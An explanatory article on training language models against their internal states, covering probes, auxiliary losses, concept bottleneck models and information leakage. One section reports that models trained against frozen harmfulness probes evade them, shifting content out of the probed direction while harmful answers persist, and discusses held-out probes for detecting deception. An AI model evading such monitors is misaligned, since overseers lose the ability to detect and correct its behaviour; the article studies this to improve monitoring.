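# Directly supervising a language model's internal representations during training

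## What it means to train a model on its internal states

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers normally train it only on its output. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make the token that came next in the training text more likely. Developers don't specify what the network should compute internally to produce these probabilities.

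Some researchers add a training target for a model's internal values, requiring one layer to encode, for example, whether a text is toxic or where each object in a story is. They hope this will make the model more reliable or easier to inspect. The recurring problem is that a network can meet such a target without changing how it produces its answers.

### Hidden states

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token position, every layer computes a list of numbers and passes it to the next layer. That list is the hidden state, or activation, written h. In a model with seven billion weights it can be 3,584 numbers long. To produce an output, the model takes the final layer's h, multiplies it with a stored vector g for each token y in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

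p(y) ∝ exp(h · g_y)

The probabilities and the loss depend on h only through the products h · g_y. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every h with Ah and every g with the inverse transpose of A times g leaves these products unchanged. The probabilities and the loss therefore stay the same, although every number in the hidden state may have changed. So training on outputs cannot give an individual number in h, such as the 17th, a meaning of its own.

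*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves by construction that two models can have arbitrarily close output probabilities even when no linear transformation turns one model's final hidden states into the other's. The paper also reports large differences between the representations of image classifiers that performed about equally well. Models may differ less in practice than the proof allows, since wider networks ended up with more similar hidden states in the paper's synthetic experiments. However, a low loss doesn't guarantee that two models' hidden states will be similar.

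A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it doesn't need to keep a running summary of them. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that this is why transformers often learn shortcuts that fit the training data but generalise poorly.

Next-token training also shapes how a model represents concepts, but nobody chooses when this happens or what form it takes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) tracks 12 linguistic properties through 19 checkpoints of two small models. Most properties became steadily easier to read from the hidden states. But the pressure that the loss put on the corresponding directions peaked early and then fell for some properties, and returned later in training for others.

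### Reading a property with a probe

To find out whether a hidden state carries some property, researchers fit a small classifier to it, called a probe. They run the finished model on labelled texts, collect the hidden states, and fit a vector w and a number b so that

z = w · h + b

is positive when the property is present and negative when it is absent. This is a linear probe. It measures how far the hidden state lies along one direction. The model's own weights stay as they were.

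High probe accuracy is weaker evidence about a model than it seems, partly because the probe may have learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can predict only by memorising each word's tag. On hidden states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with one extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity: 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe could have learned almost any tagging, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although 71.2% on random tags is still high.

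Even a selective probe does not show whether the model uses the property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limitation to the procedure, in which researchers train the probe after the model and score it without using the model's own predictions. In the experiments in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered properties such as tense about equally well from models that needed them for their task and from models that did not.

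One can test whether a model uses a property by removing that property from its hidden states. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a model that predicts words from their surroundings. They fitted a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions it relied on from the hidden states, and repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

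| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities (people, places and so on) | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe can find the start of a phrase from BERT's internal representations with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common label. Yet BERT predicts words just as well after this information is deleted. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate with importance for the task. Elazar and colleagues deleted the information at the end of the network, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. A finding that a property is "unused" therefore applies only to the part of the model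 tested.

Newer models still show a gap between what a probe can read from their hidden states and what affects their output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B into thousands of component features. They compared the features a truthfulness probe relied on most with those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. The two lists shared about 12% of their entries. Deleting shared features flipped 13 to 27% of answers, while deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a starker case in OLMo-2-1B. A probe accurately read the correct running estimate of a hidden variable, but replacing the entire hidden state failed to steer the output. The same intervention worked in other experiments in the paper.

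### Adding a target to the loss

Supervising a hidden state usually means adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = task loss + λ × auxiliary loss

The task loss is the ordinary error on the output. The auxiliary loss is the error between a value read from the model's internal states and a target for that value. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) shows about the simplest version, in a planning system rather than a language model. It trains one linear head per quantity of interest, adds each head's squared error to the loss, and discards the heads after training. The targets don't have to come from human labels. Teoh and colleagues train each hidden state to predict the model's own next hidden state, given the next token. They prove that if a model did both this and next-token prediction perfectly, each hidden state would contain everything from the past that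 helps predict the future. Their helper network is also needed only during training.

The value of λ sets how much the task loss can rise in exchange for a lower auxiliary loss. At λ = 0.1, a fall of 1 in the auxiliary loss offsets a rise of 0.1 in the task loss. Suppose both losses depend on a single number h, with task loss h² (lowest at h = 0) and auxiliary loss (h − 1)² (lowest at h = 1). The total loss, h² + λ(h − 1)², is smallest at h = λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, h is 0.5 and both losses are 0.25. At λ = 9, h is 0.9, so the auxiliary loss falls to 0.01 and the task loss rises to 0.81.

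Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, so training may bring both losses close to zero at almost any λ. But with that much room, the model can also satisfy the auxiliary loss without changing its answer.

### A model with two numbers

Let the hidden state consist of just h₁ and h₂. The network reads the start of a sentence. The concept c is 1 if the sentence is about sport and 0 otherwise, and the answer y is 1 if the next word is "goal" and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary head reads h₁ and the output head reads h₂:

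total loss = (h₂ − y)² + λ(h₁ − c)²

Given a sentence about a striker that ends in "goal", a trained network computes h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, and both losses are zero. If we then set h₁ to 0 by hand, as if the sentence were about something else, the output is still 1 because it equals h₂. No value of h₁ can change the output, and a larger λ would not have helped, because λ only affects how strongly training pushes h₁ towards c. We call h₁ an unused readout because it gives the correct reading, possibly on every new sentence too, but can't be used to control the output.

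The auxiliary loss may still have had an effect. In a real network, the earlier layers compute h₁ and h₂ from shared weights, so training h₁ can change h₂ for better or worse. An improvement in the model's accuracy therefore doesn't prove that its output depends on the concept.

Connecting h₁ to the output doesn't guarantee that the model uses the concept either. Let the output be a·h₁ + b·h₂, and suppose that in the training data the next word is "goal" exactly when the sentence is about sport. Then h₁ and h₂ can be equal everywhere, in which case any a and b that add up to 1 fit perfectly. The loss is the same whether the model relies entirely on the concept (a = 1) or ignores it (a = 0). A designer can make the model use the concept by removing h₂, so that every prediction has to pass through h₁. Models built this way are prone to leakage, where the concept's value carries information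 about the answer beyond what its name covers.

### Three ways to use internals in training

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a February 2026 essay by Google DeepMind interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, describes several ways to train a model on its internal states, including an auxiliary loss.

One way to train a model on its internal states is to differentiate the loss through the readout. For a linear probe, the derivative of the reading z with respect to the hidden state h is the probe's weight vector w, so the gradient gives the exact direction in which to move each hidden state to change the reading. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen use a probe that scores each token for harmfulness and add a penalty of max(0, 1 + z), which is zero once z is at or below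 −1. A second term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

A probe's reading of internal states can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model writes a text, receives a score, and becomes more likely to write texts that score well. Training uses only the score and doesn't differentiate through the probe, so it gets no gradient for how to change the reading. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to reward a model for retracting or correcting its false claims. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new text, so the model in training can raise its score only by writing something different. The fuller account of that experiment covers an argument, based on the mathematics of policy gradients, that rewards should be harder to evade than differentiated losses.

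**Editing the activations during training** does not require a score. The trainer adds a chosen direction v to the hidden state h, or removes that direction by replacing h with h − (h · v)v, where v has length 1. The ordinary task loss then trains the weights with the edit in place. Nanda expects this to work best when the training task has more than one solution. Gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution, so an edit that makes the unwanted one harder to reach may be enough. If the model can only do the task by undoing the edit, training pushes much harder to undo it.

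Any of these can use a fixed readout or one that the trainer refits as the model changes. Nanda suspects that refitting makes training more effective and the final model harder to probe.

### Used, unused or evaded

When the auxiliary loss falls to zero, the model may be using the variable, leaving it unused, or evading the probe, and the loss curve looks the same in all three cases.

Intervening on a variable shows whether a model uses it, provided that the experimenter knows what result the change should produce. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained models to write down the current state of a puzzle after every move. They then altered the hidden state behind one written state, left the visible text alone, and checked whether the model applied the next move to the altered state. It did so in 80% of cases in one puzzle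 and 91% in another, against about 2% for random edits of equal rank. When they changed the upcoming move, the answer changed to match. This control matters because a large enough change to the hidden state can alter an output without acting through the variable. In two language tasks, Shih and colleagues found that steering vectors which changed the answer were 26 and 77 times as large as the typical natural difference in the hidden state.

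If a well-aimed intervention has no effect, the model doesn't use the readout, at least at that layer. Supervision may still have helped, which can be checked by testing the model and one trained at λ = 0 on data unlike the training set. If the supervised model does better, the auxiliary loss has improved the shared weights, even though the variable can't be used to steer the model. If the two perform alike, the supervision has only produced a readable label.

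Evasion arises when training penalises a probe's reading. In the two-number model, a frozen probe might treat h₁ as a sign of harmful content, while the output depends on h₁. Training can then remove the penalty without changing the behaviour by bringing h₁ to zero, moving the same content into h₂, and shifting the output's weight from h₁ to h₂. The ETH Zurich and Tübingen experiments produced this result with frozen probes. The probe loss went to zero, but the harmfulness of the answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for every model and type of probe. Refitting the probes during training did reduce harmful answers.

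Testing behaviour on new prompts exposes evasion when the bad behaviour is visible. Deception, for example, may not be visible, so detecting it requires a held-out check, meaning a measurement that played no part in training. The usual check is a new probe fitted to the finished model. If it detects the property where the frozen probe does not, the model still represents that property in a different form. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that held-out probes stayed accurate when a probe had supplied the training preferences, but became much less accurate when an ordinary output classifier had supplied them. Probes can therefore become less accurate even when nobody trains against them. A held-out probe that still works shows that the property can be detected, not that the model behaves well. The probe also stops being held out once developers use it to choose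 between training runs, and this problem underlies much of the dispute over reserving internal states for auditing.

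## The original concept bottleneck model and the problem of leakage

A concept bottleneck model makes every prediction through a layer of named concepts, as the two-number model would if h₂ were removed. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) described the version that later work builds on. Like much of the later research, they worked with images rather than text.

### Predicting through named concepts

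The model has two parts. A network g takes an input x, such as a photograph of a bird, and computes k numbers, one for each concept on a list fixed in advance (wing colour, beak shape and so on). A smaller network f then computes the label from those k numbers alone. To turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues shrink one of its layers to k numbers and add a loss that pulls each number towards its concept. For one training example with label y and true concept values c₁ to c_k, the joint loss is

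total loss = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

L_Y is the error on the label, and L_C is the error on a single concept. This is the auxiliary loss described earlier, except that f now receives only the predicted concepts as input.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from images, and f learns to predict the label from the true concept values. At test time f receives g's predictions instead.
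- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- In joint training, both parts learn together on the loss above. The error on the label can then change what g puts into the concept values.

### Birds and knee X-rays

One task was to identify which of 200 species a bird belonged to, using 11,788 photographs and 112 yes/no concepts. The crowdworkers' concept labels were noisy, so for each concept, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the majority label for that species. The other task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had assessed, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

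The table gives the errors on new images. The X-ray errors are root mean square errors, measured in grades for the label and in standard deviations for the concepts.

| Model | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
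| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (linear probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |
| Ordinary network with auxiliary concept loss | 0.425 | not given | 16.2% | not given |

When trained jointly, the bottleneck model did no worse than an ordinary network on X-rays and 2.4 points worse on birds. Concepts could also be read from the bottleneck much more accurately than with a probe on an ordinary network. But the most accurate bird model had no bottleneck, only an auxiliary concept loss on its last layer, so it did not use its concept predictions to classify the birds.

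A bottleneck model computes the label from the concept values, so a user can correct a concept and get a new answer. Koh and colleagues tested this with a simulated expert, replacing predicted concepts with the recorded true values. Correcting two concepts cut the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird classification also improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of concepts. They acknowledge that the bird result is optimistic, because the simulated expert never makes mistakes and all birds of a species are given the same concept values.

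Independent models gained most from correction, since their f had been trained on true concept values. One joint X-ray model, trained with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, got slightly worse when it received the correct concepts. This suggests that its concept values encoded more than the concepts they were named after.

### How a concept value can carry the answer

Suppose species A and B both have striped wings, the training set contains equally many of each, and "striped wing" is the only concept. The true concept value is then 1 for every bird. A jointly trained g outputs 0.9 for species A and 0.7 for species B. With a cut-off at 0.5, both count as "yes", so concept accuracy is 100%. But f can apply its own cut-off at 0.8 and name the species correctly every time. If g passed on only "yes" or "no", f would receive the same value for every bird and could do no better than 50% accuracy.

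Joint training favours this solution. With cross-entropy as the loss, the concept error averages (−ln 0.9 − ln 0.7)/2 = 0.23. If g gave 0.99 for every bird, the concept error would be 0.01, so this solution adds 0.22. But it also reduces the label error from ln 2 = 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to nearly zero. The total loss therefore falls whenever λ is below about 3.1, and Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for birds. A larger λ would not remove the incentive, because f can magnify a small difference. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.98 separate the species just as well and add only 0.005 to the concept error.

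Suppose an expert confirms that a bird of species B has striped wings by changing the value from 0.7 to 1. The new value is above f's cut-off, so this accurate correction changes the prediction from B, which was right, to A, which is wrong.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A concept leaks information about the task if its predicted value Ĉ tells more about the label Y than its true value C does:

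I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

In the example, the true value gives no information about the species, so the right-hand side is 0, while the left-hand side is 1 bit. A concept can also leak information about another concept, if its predicted value gives more information about the other concept than its true value does. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) treats leakage as a kind of shortcut learning that occurs when the concepts leave out information in the image that helps predict the label.

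### Leakage in trained models

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) give the clearest demonstration of leakage in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They trained X-ray models with only one concept in the bottleneck, for each of the ten concepts in turn. For comparison, they predicted the grade from the radiologist's true value for the same concept. Predictions from the true values had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, while the joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. For one concept, the joint model's error was 0.44, compared with 0.80 from the true value. A joint model with all ten concepts did hardly better, at 0.42, so the single concept's predicted value carried most of the information about the grade that the network extracted from the X-ray. Independent models had errors close to those from the true values.

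Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image affects a prediction, and found that the prediction of "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird. This is weaker evidence, since they doubt that saliency methods suit the purpose. Even if the maps are right, the result is unsurprising, because all birds of a species have the same concept labels, so a network can get the wing pattern right by recognising the species.

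Leakage can occur even when g is trained before it has any contact with the label, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a sequential bottleneck with just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The task was to tell odd digits from even ones. The true answer to both concept questions is "no" for every image, so f should score 50%, but it scored 69%. A classifier's confidence depends on how far an input lies from its decision boundary, so it also carries information about what else is in the image. f learned to use this information even though nobody had trained g to pass it on.

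Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing from the list. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label depended on three independent yes/no properties, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. They scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A network that received the true values of the two concepts reached 0.875. The joint bottleneck reached 0.999, so its two concept values must have carried information about the third property. In a further experiment, forcing the concept values to be uncorrelated did not eliminate the leakage, because uncorrelated variables can still contain information about each other.

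### What it costs to prevent leakage

The obvious remedy for leakage is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tests this on data whose concepts are designed to be uninformative about the label. A bottleneck that passed on probabilities (soft concepts) still classified accurately. Thresholding them to yes or no (hard concepts) reduced accuracy to about 50%, as it should when the concepts are uninformative.

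Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much performance models lose on real tasks when they use hard concepts. They trained f on true yes/no values, so it could not learn a code in the decimals. At test time, they sampled many yes/no lists from g's probabilities and averaged f's predictions over them. The table shows their results for birds, where a bird counts towards concept accuracy only if the model gets all 112 concepts right.

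| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ = 0.01, the joint model identified the species correctly for 82% of birds but predicted every concept correctly for almost none. Koh and colleagues had reported an error of 3.1% per concept at the same λ, the lowest of their three schemes. These results are compatible because 3.1% of 112 concepts is an average of about three and a half mistakes per bird, so a model can have a low error per concept even when nearly every explanation contains a mistake.

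Models with hard concepts were 3.2 points less accurate at predicting species than the best soft model. Havasi and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the way g predicts each concept separately, so it can't represent the fact that fur and scales never occur together. Their improved model predicts the concepts one after another, basing each prediction on the earlier ones, and comes within a point of the best soft model. By their timings, training took about five times as long on birds, and about seven times as long on a hospital task that involves predicting a risk score from patients' vital signs. The comparison with soft models is imperfect because the hard bird models had a two-layer f and the soft ones had a linear f.

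These figures also depend on a complete list of concepts. Havasi and colleagues define completeness as

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

which is the share of the available information about the label that the true concepts contain. It was 1 in both tasks. When they withheld concepts, hard models fell behind, and Havasi and colleagues added a side channel to make up the loss.

Hard concepts don't fully prevent leakage in every design. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes/no concepts captured more information about digit images than expected, because many crude distinctions can together identify an image quite precisely. If f is trained on g's thresholded predictions, it could learn to use this extra information. Havasi and colleagues prevented this by training f on the true concept values.

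*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) keeps continuous values but requires the model to predict its internal representation from each concept, as well as the concept from the representation. In the striped-wing example, the true concept is the same for both species, so the model predicts the same value for both, and the gap between 0.9 and 0.7 counts as an error.

### The case for allowing some leakage

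Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because the list of concepts is nearly always incomplete. With only 22 of the bird concepts, an independent bottleneck identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time. A hybrid model that added 500 unlabelled numbers to the 22 concepts was correct 73.3% of the time.

Models of this kind often ignore corrections, since f can get what it needs from the unlabelled numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy is to add the label error that remains after someone has corrected every concept:

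L_int = L_Y(f(g(x) with every concept set to its true value), y)

During training, f therefore has to predict the label from both the true concept values and the unlabelled numbers. He suggests that gradient descent can then more easily train the model to read the concepts from their own slots than to encode them a second time elsewhere. The results fit this. With a large weight on L_int, the hybrid model improved when it received corrections, and its concepts were about as accurate as the independent model's. For each species, he also compared the five most heavily weighted inputs to f in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two independent models that differed only in random seed and 2.0 for a hybrid trained without L_int.

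Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" when it supplies what the concepts lack and still lets a user change each concept. This seems right as a reply to the claim that leakage always ruins intervention, but it is less convincing on interpretability. The hybrid model was 25.7 points more accurate than the independent one, and most of that gain presumably comes from unlabelled numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict bottleneck explains no more while predicting much worse. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to correct a bird classifier, but it doesn't help anyone check whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, because the unlabelled numbers are where that would be hidden. He accepts that leakage may cause trouble when the data change or when it encourages shortcuts, and leaves those concerns aside.

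### Concept labels from other models

Concept labels are expensive, so many recent bottlenecks get them from foundation models (large models trained on broad data). A language model may generate the list of concepts. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, then supplies the labels. The quality of these labels limits how good the bottleneck can be, even without leakage.

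In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared three such designs with expert labels on three datasets. On some tasks, the machine-made labels differed considerably from the experts', even when experts had written the concept descriptions. The models often predicted the right final label from poor concepts. Concept accuracy was only weakly related to other measures of quality, such as whether one concept's value contains information about another.

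In *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), experts label a few images, and a statistical model for each concept spreads those labels to other images that the vision-language model represents similarly. This method predicted concepts more accurately than vision-language labels alone, even with expert labels for as little as 1% of the data.

Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to do without experts by filtering the proposed concepts. An object detector gives each concept a confidence score for an image, and the method keeps only concepts that score above a threshold. Li and Huai choose the threshold on separate data, which gives a mathematical guarantee about the average quality of the selected concepts on new images of the same kind. Quality here means that the concepts fit the image's class, cover the range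 of proposed concepts and don't repeat each other. None of these criteria compares a label with an expert's judgement, so the guarantee doesn't show that the labels are correct.

### Testing whether a bottleneck is faithful

Since a leaking model can have high label accuracy and low average concept error, tests of faithfulness need a comparison with the true concepts. Debole and colleagues' 2025 paper extends the single-concept test to the whole bottleneck. They rank the concepts from least to most correlated with the label. They then train one simple classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's predicted values, and record by how much the second outscores the first. They repeat this for every ℓ up to k:

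LEAK = (1/k) Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0) / (1 − average score from true concepts)

If the true concepts score 0.6 at every step and the predicted ones 0.7, LEAK is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so leakage has supplied a quarter of what the true concepts left unexplained. A LEAK of zero does not rule out leakage, because the classifiers are linear and can miss information encoded nonlinearly. Mistakes in the predicted concepts also lower the score, which can offset the increase from leaked information.

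A cruder test is to replace the concepts with nonsense. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave bottlenecks random strings of letters as concepts, and the models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a task with 100 classes. Terms from Roman law worked equally well. The reason is that many recent designs compute the concepts from the image's representation v with one matrix, W_c, and the label from the concepts with another, W_f. Then

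W_f (W_c v) = (W_f W_c) v

which is a single linear classifier applied to v. If there are at least as many independent concepts as numbers in v, W_f can undo W_c completely, and the names of the concepts make no difference.

Tapli and colleagues fix this by making the step from image to concepts non-linear, and propose that researchers routinely compare relevant with irrelevant concepts. This test is worth running because it is easy to run and a model that fails it has no meaningful bottleneck. But passing it doesn't rule out leakage. The digit model that scored 69% with irrelevant concepts had a non-linear g.

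Correcting concepts tests whether f uses them, but can't show that f uses nothing else. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model passes this test even though its f also receives 500 unlabelled inputs. There would be good evidence that the concepts explain the whole prediction if f did no better with predicted concept values than with true ones, including when the bottleneck contains only a few concepts or irrelevant ones, and if correcting concepts at test time improved the answers.

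A model could meet all these conditions and still detect "striped wing" from something other than the wing. Testing for this requires images in which the usual associations no longer hold. Koh and colleagues made such a set by pasting each species onto its own type of background for training, then switching the backgrounds for testing. The bottleneck models misidentified the species in 48 to 50% of the test images, compared with 63% for the ordinary network. But their concept error was about 7%, compared with about 3% on the original photographs, which suggests that some of the concepts had come to depend on the background.

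## Concept bottlenecks in language models: the CB-LLM experiments

Koh and colleagues could train on concept labels that people had already collected. Large text datasets rarely have such labels, and a model that writes text must choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues built two kinds of concept bottleneck model, which they call CB-LLMs, from pretrained language models. One classifies text and the other generates it. The classifier makes every prediction through named concepts, while the generator also has a side channel that bypasses them. Experiments with the side channel show that a language model can encode a concept accurately but hardly use it.

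### Building the classifier

The classification experiments use four datasets. The classifier has to label film reviews (SST2) and business reviews (Yelp) as positive or negative, and sort news stories (AGnews) into four topics and encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) into 14 categories.

Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate the concepts. For each class, they gave it four handwritten examples and asked for more features common in texts of that class. The examples for negative Yelp reviews included "Overpriced" and "Unappetizing food". They ended up with 208 concepts for SST2 and 476 for DBpedia, and each concept belongs to the class for which ChatGPT listed it.

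Every training text then needs a score for every concept. Asking a language model about each pair would have taken more than 266 million queries for DBpedia. Sun and colleagues used a sentence embedding model E instead, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score of concept j for text x is

S_j(x) = E(concept j) · E(x)

E processes each text and each concept only once, which took about 1.6 hours for 560,000 texts. These scores are rough, so the next step corrects them:

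S′_j(x) = S_j(x) if S_j(x) is positive and concept j belongs to the class of x, and 0 otherwise

Sun and colleagues add a concept layer, with one neuron per concept, on top of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They train both RoBERTa and the new layer to make the neurons' values as similar as possible to the corrected scores. They then set negative values to zero and train a linear layer to predict the class from the concept values. A penalty keeps most of the linear layer's weights at or near zero, so each class depends on few concepts. A concept's contribution to a class is its value times its weight, and the largest contributions serve as the explanation of a prediction.

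| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AGnews | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without the correction | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| CB-LLM with the correction | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Bottleneck with concept labels from Llama3-8B | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, no bottleneck | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

The claim that the bottleneck loses almost no accuracy depends on the correction. CB-LLM was within 0.6 points of ordinary RoBERTa on every dataset with the correction, but up to 5 points worse without it. The uncorrected version also did worse than the bottleneck with labels from Llama3-8B on three of the four datasets, although Llama had labelled only 1,000 texts in each. With GPT-2 in place of RoBERTa, the uncorrected version did better than that bottleneck on all four.

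### What the correction step adds

Sun and colleagues present the correction as a way to fix inaccurate scores, and in some cases it surely does. For example, DBpedia's concepts include "the artist's born date" and an equivalent for athletes. A text that gives a footballer's date of birth will probably score high on both, and the correction removes the artist score.

But the rule uses the class label to determine which scores are wrong. Suppose a positive review praises a restaurant's food and complains about its prices. The review should score on "overpriced", but that concept belongs to the negative class, so the correction sets the score to 0. After the correction, every text has non-zero scores only for concepts of its own class, so anyone could identify the class from the scores without knowing what any concept means. If there are two equally common classes and each text keeps at least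 one positive score, the targets carry the full 1 bit of information about the label.

By learning to match these targets, RoBERTa also learns to predict the class, which the linear layer can recover by adding up each class's concept scores. Much of the accuracy gain, about 3.5 points on average, may therefore come from ordinary training on class labels and not from better concepts. Sun and colleagues don't report this; it is an inference from the correction formula. One could test it by replacing every score that remains after the correction with a random positive number, so that the targets contain only the class. If accuracy stayed the same, better concept scores could not be the reason for the gain.

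Standard leakage measures would miss this problem, because they compare predicted concept values with true ones. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn such a measure into a training penalty for each concept:

L_leak = [(I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)]²

Here ĉ is the predicted value, c is the true value, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label. If the corrected scores are treated as the true values, a layer that reproduces them exactly has a penalty of zero, even though every score contains information about the label. The penalty would even push the layer to encode the label, since it also rises when ĉ carries less information about the label than c does.

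*Concept Layers* (2025) objects that CB-LLMs rely on an external language model for their concepts, work only for the task they were built for, and have their bottleneck at the last layer. The closest evidence on the correction comes from image models. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) shuffled the concept labels between training images, so the labels carried no information about their images. On a task with 100 classes, a bottleneck that passed on only yes or no fell to 1% accuracy, which is chance. The label-free concept bottleneck, the image method from which CB-LLM takes its similarity measure, still scored 65%, almost as much as with the real labels. Its linear layer reads continuous values, as CB-LLM's does. Park did not test text models, but the result is a good reason not to treat CB-LLM's accuracy as evidence that its concepts match their names.

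*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) presents a similar design for images more favourably, as a way to reduce leakage. That design also uses class labels to annotate concepts. It may well reduce leakage in one sense, because encoding the label in the decimals of a concept value helps a network less if the target already contains the label.

### Human ratings and concept unlearning

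To check the concepts more directly, Sun and colleagues showed paid online workers a concept's name and the five texts on which its neuron had the highest values. The workers rated the match from 1 to 5. CB-LLM averaged 4.12, against 2.75 for the bottleneck with Llama's labels, though the two tied at 3.47 on SST2. The study was small, with only five neurons per dataset, chosen for their high activations, and three workers per question. The paper's appendix instead describes the comparison as one with randomly chosen texts.

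An earlier workshop paper, *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), reports a larger study that did use random texts. Workers rated CB-LLM 3.92 and the random texts 3.08, slightly above the middle of the scale, which makes a rating of about 4 less impressive.

Workers also preferred CB-LLM's explanations to random ones, but the random explanations came from the concepts of all classes. In the survey's sample question, one of the two explanations for a negative review includes "Excellent odor removal". Picking concepts at random from the correct class alone would have avoided such mistakes. Some of CB-LLM's own explanations look like random picks from the correct class. For a positive restaurant review that mentions sushi and helpful staff, the five main reasons in the workshop paper include "Great warranty and support".

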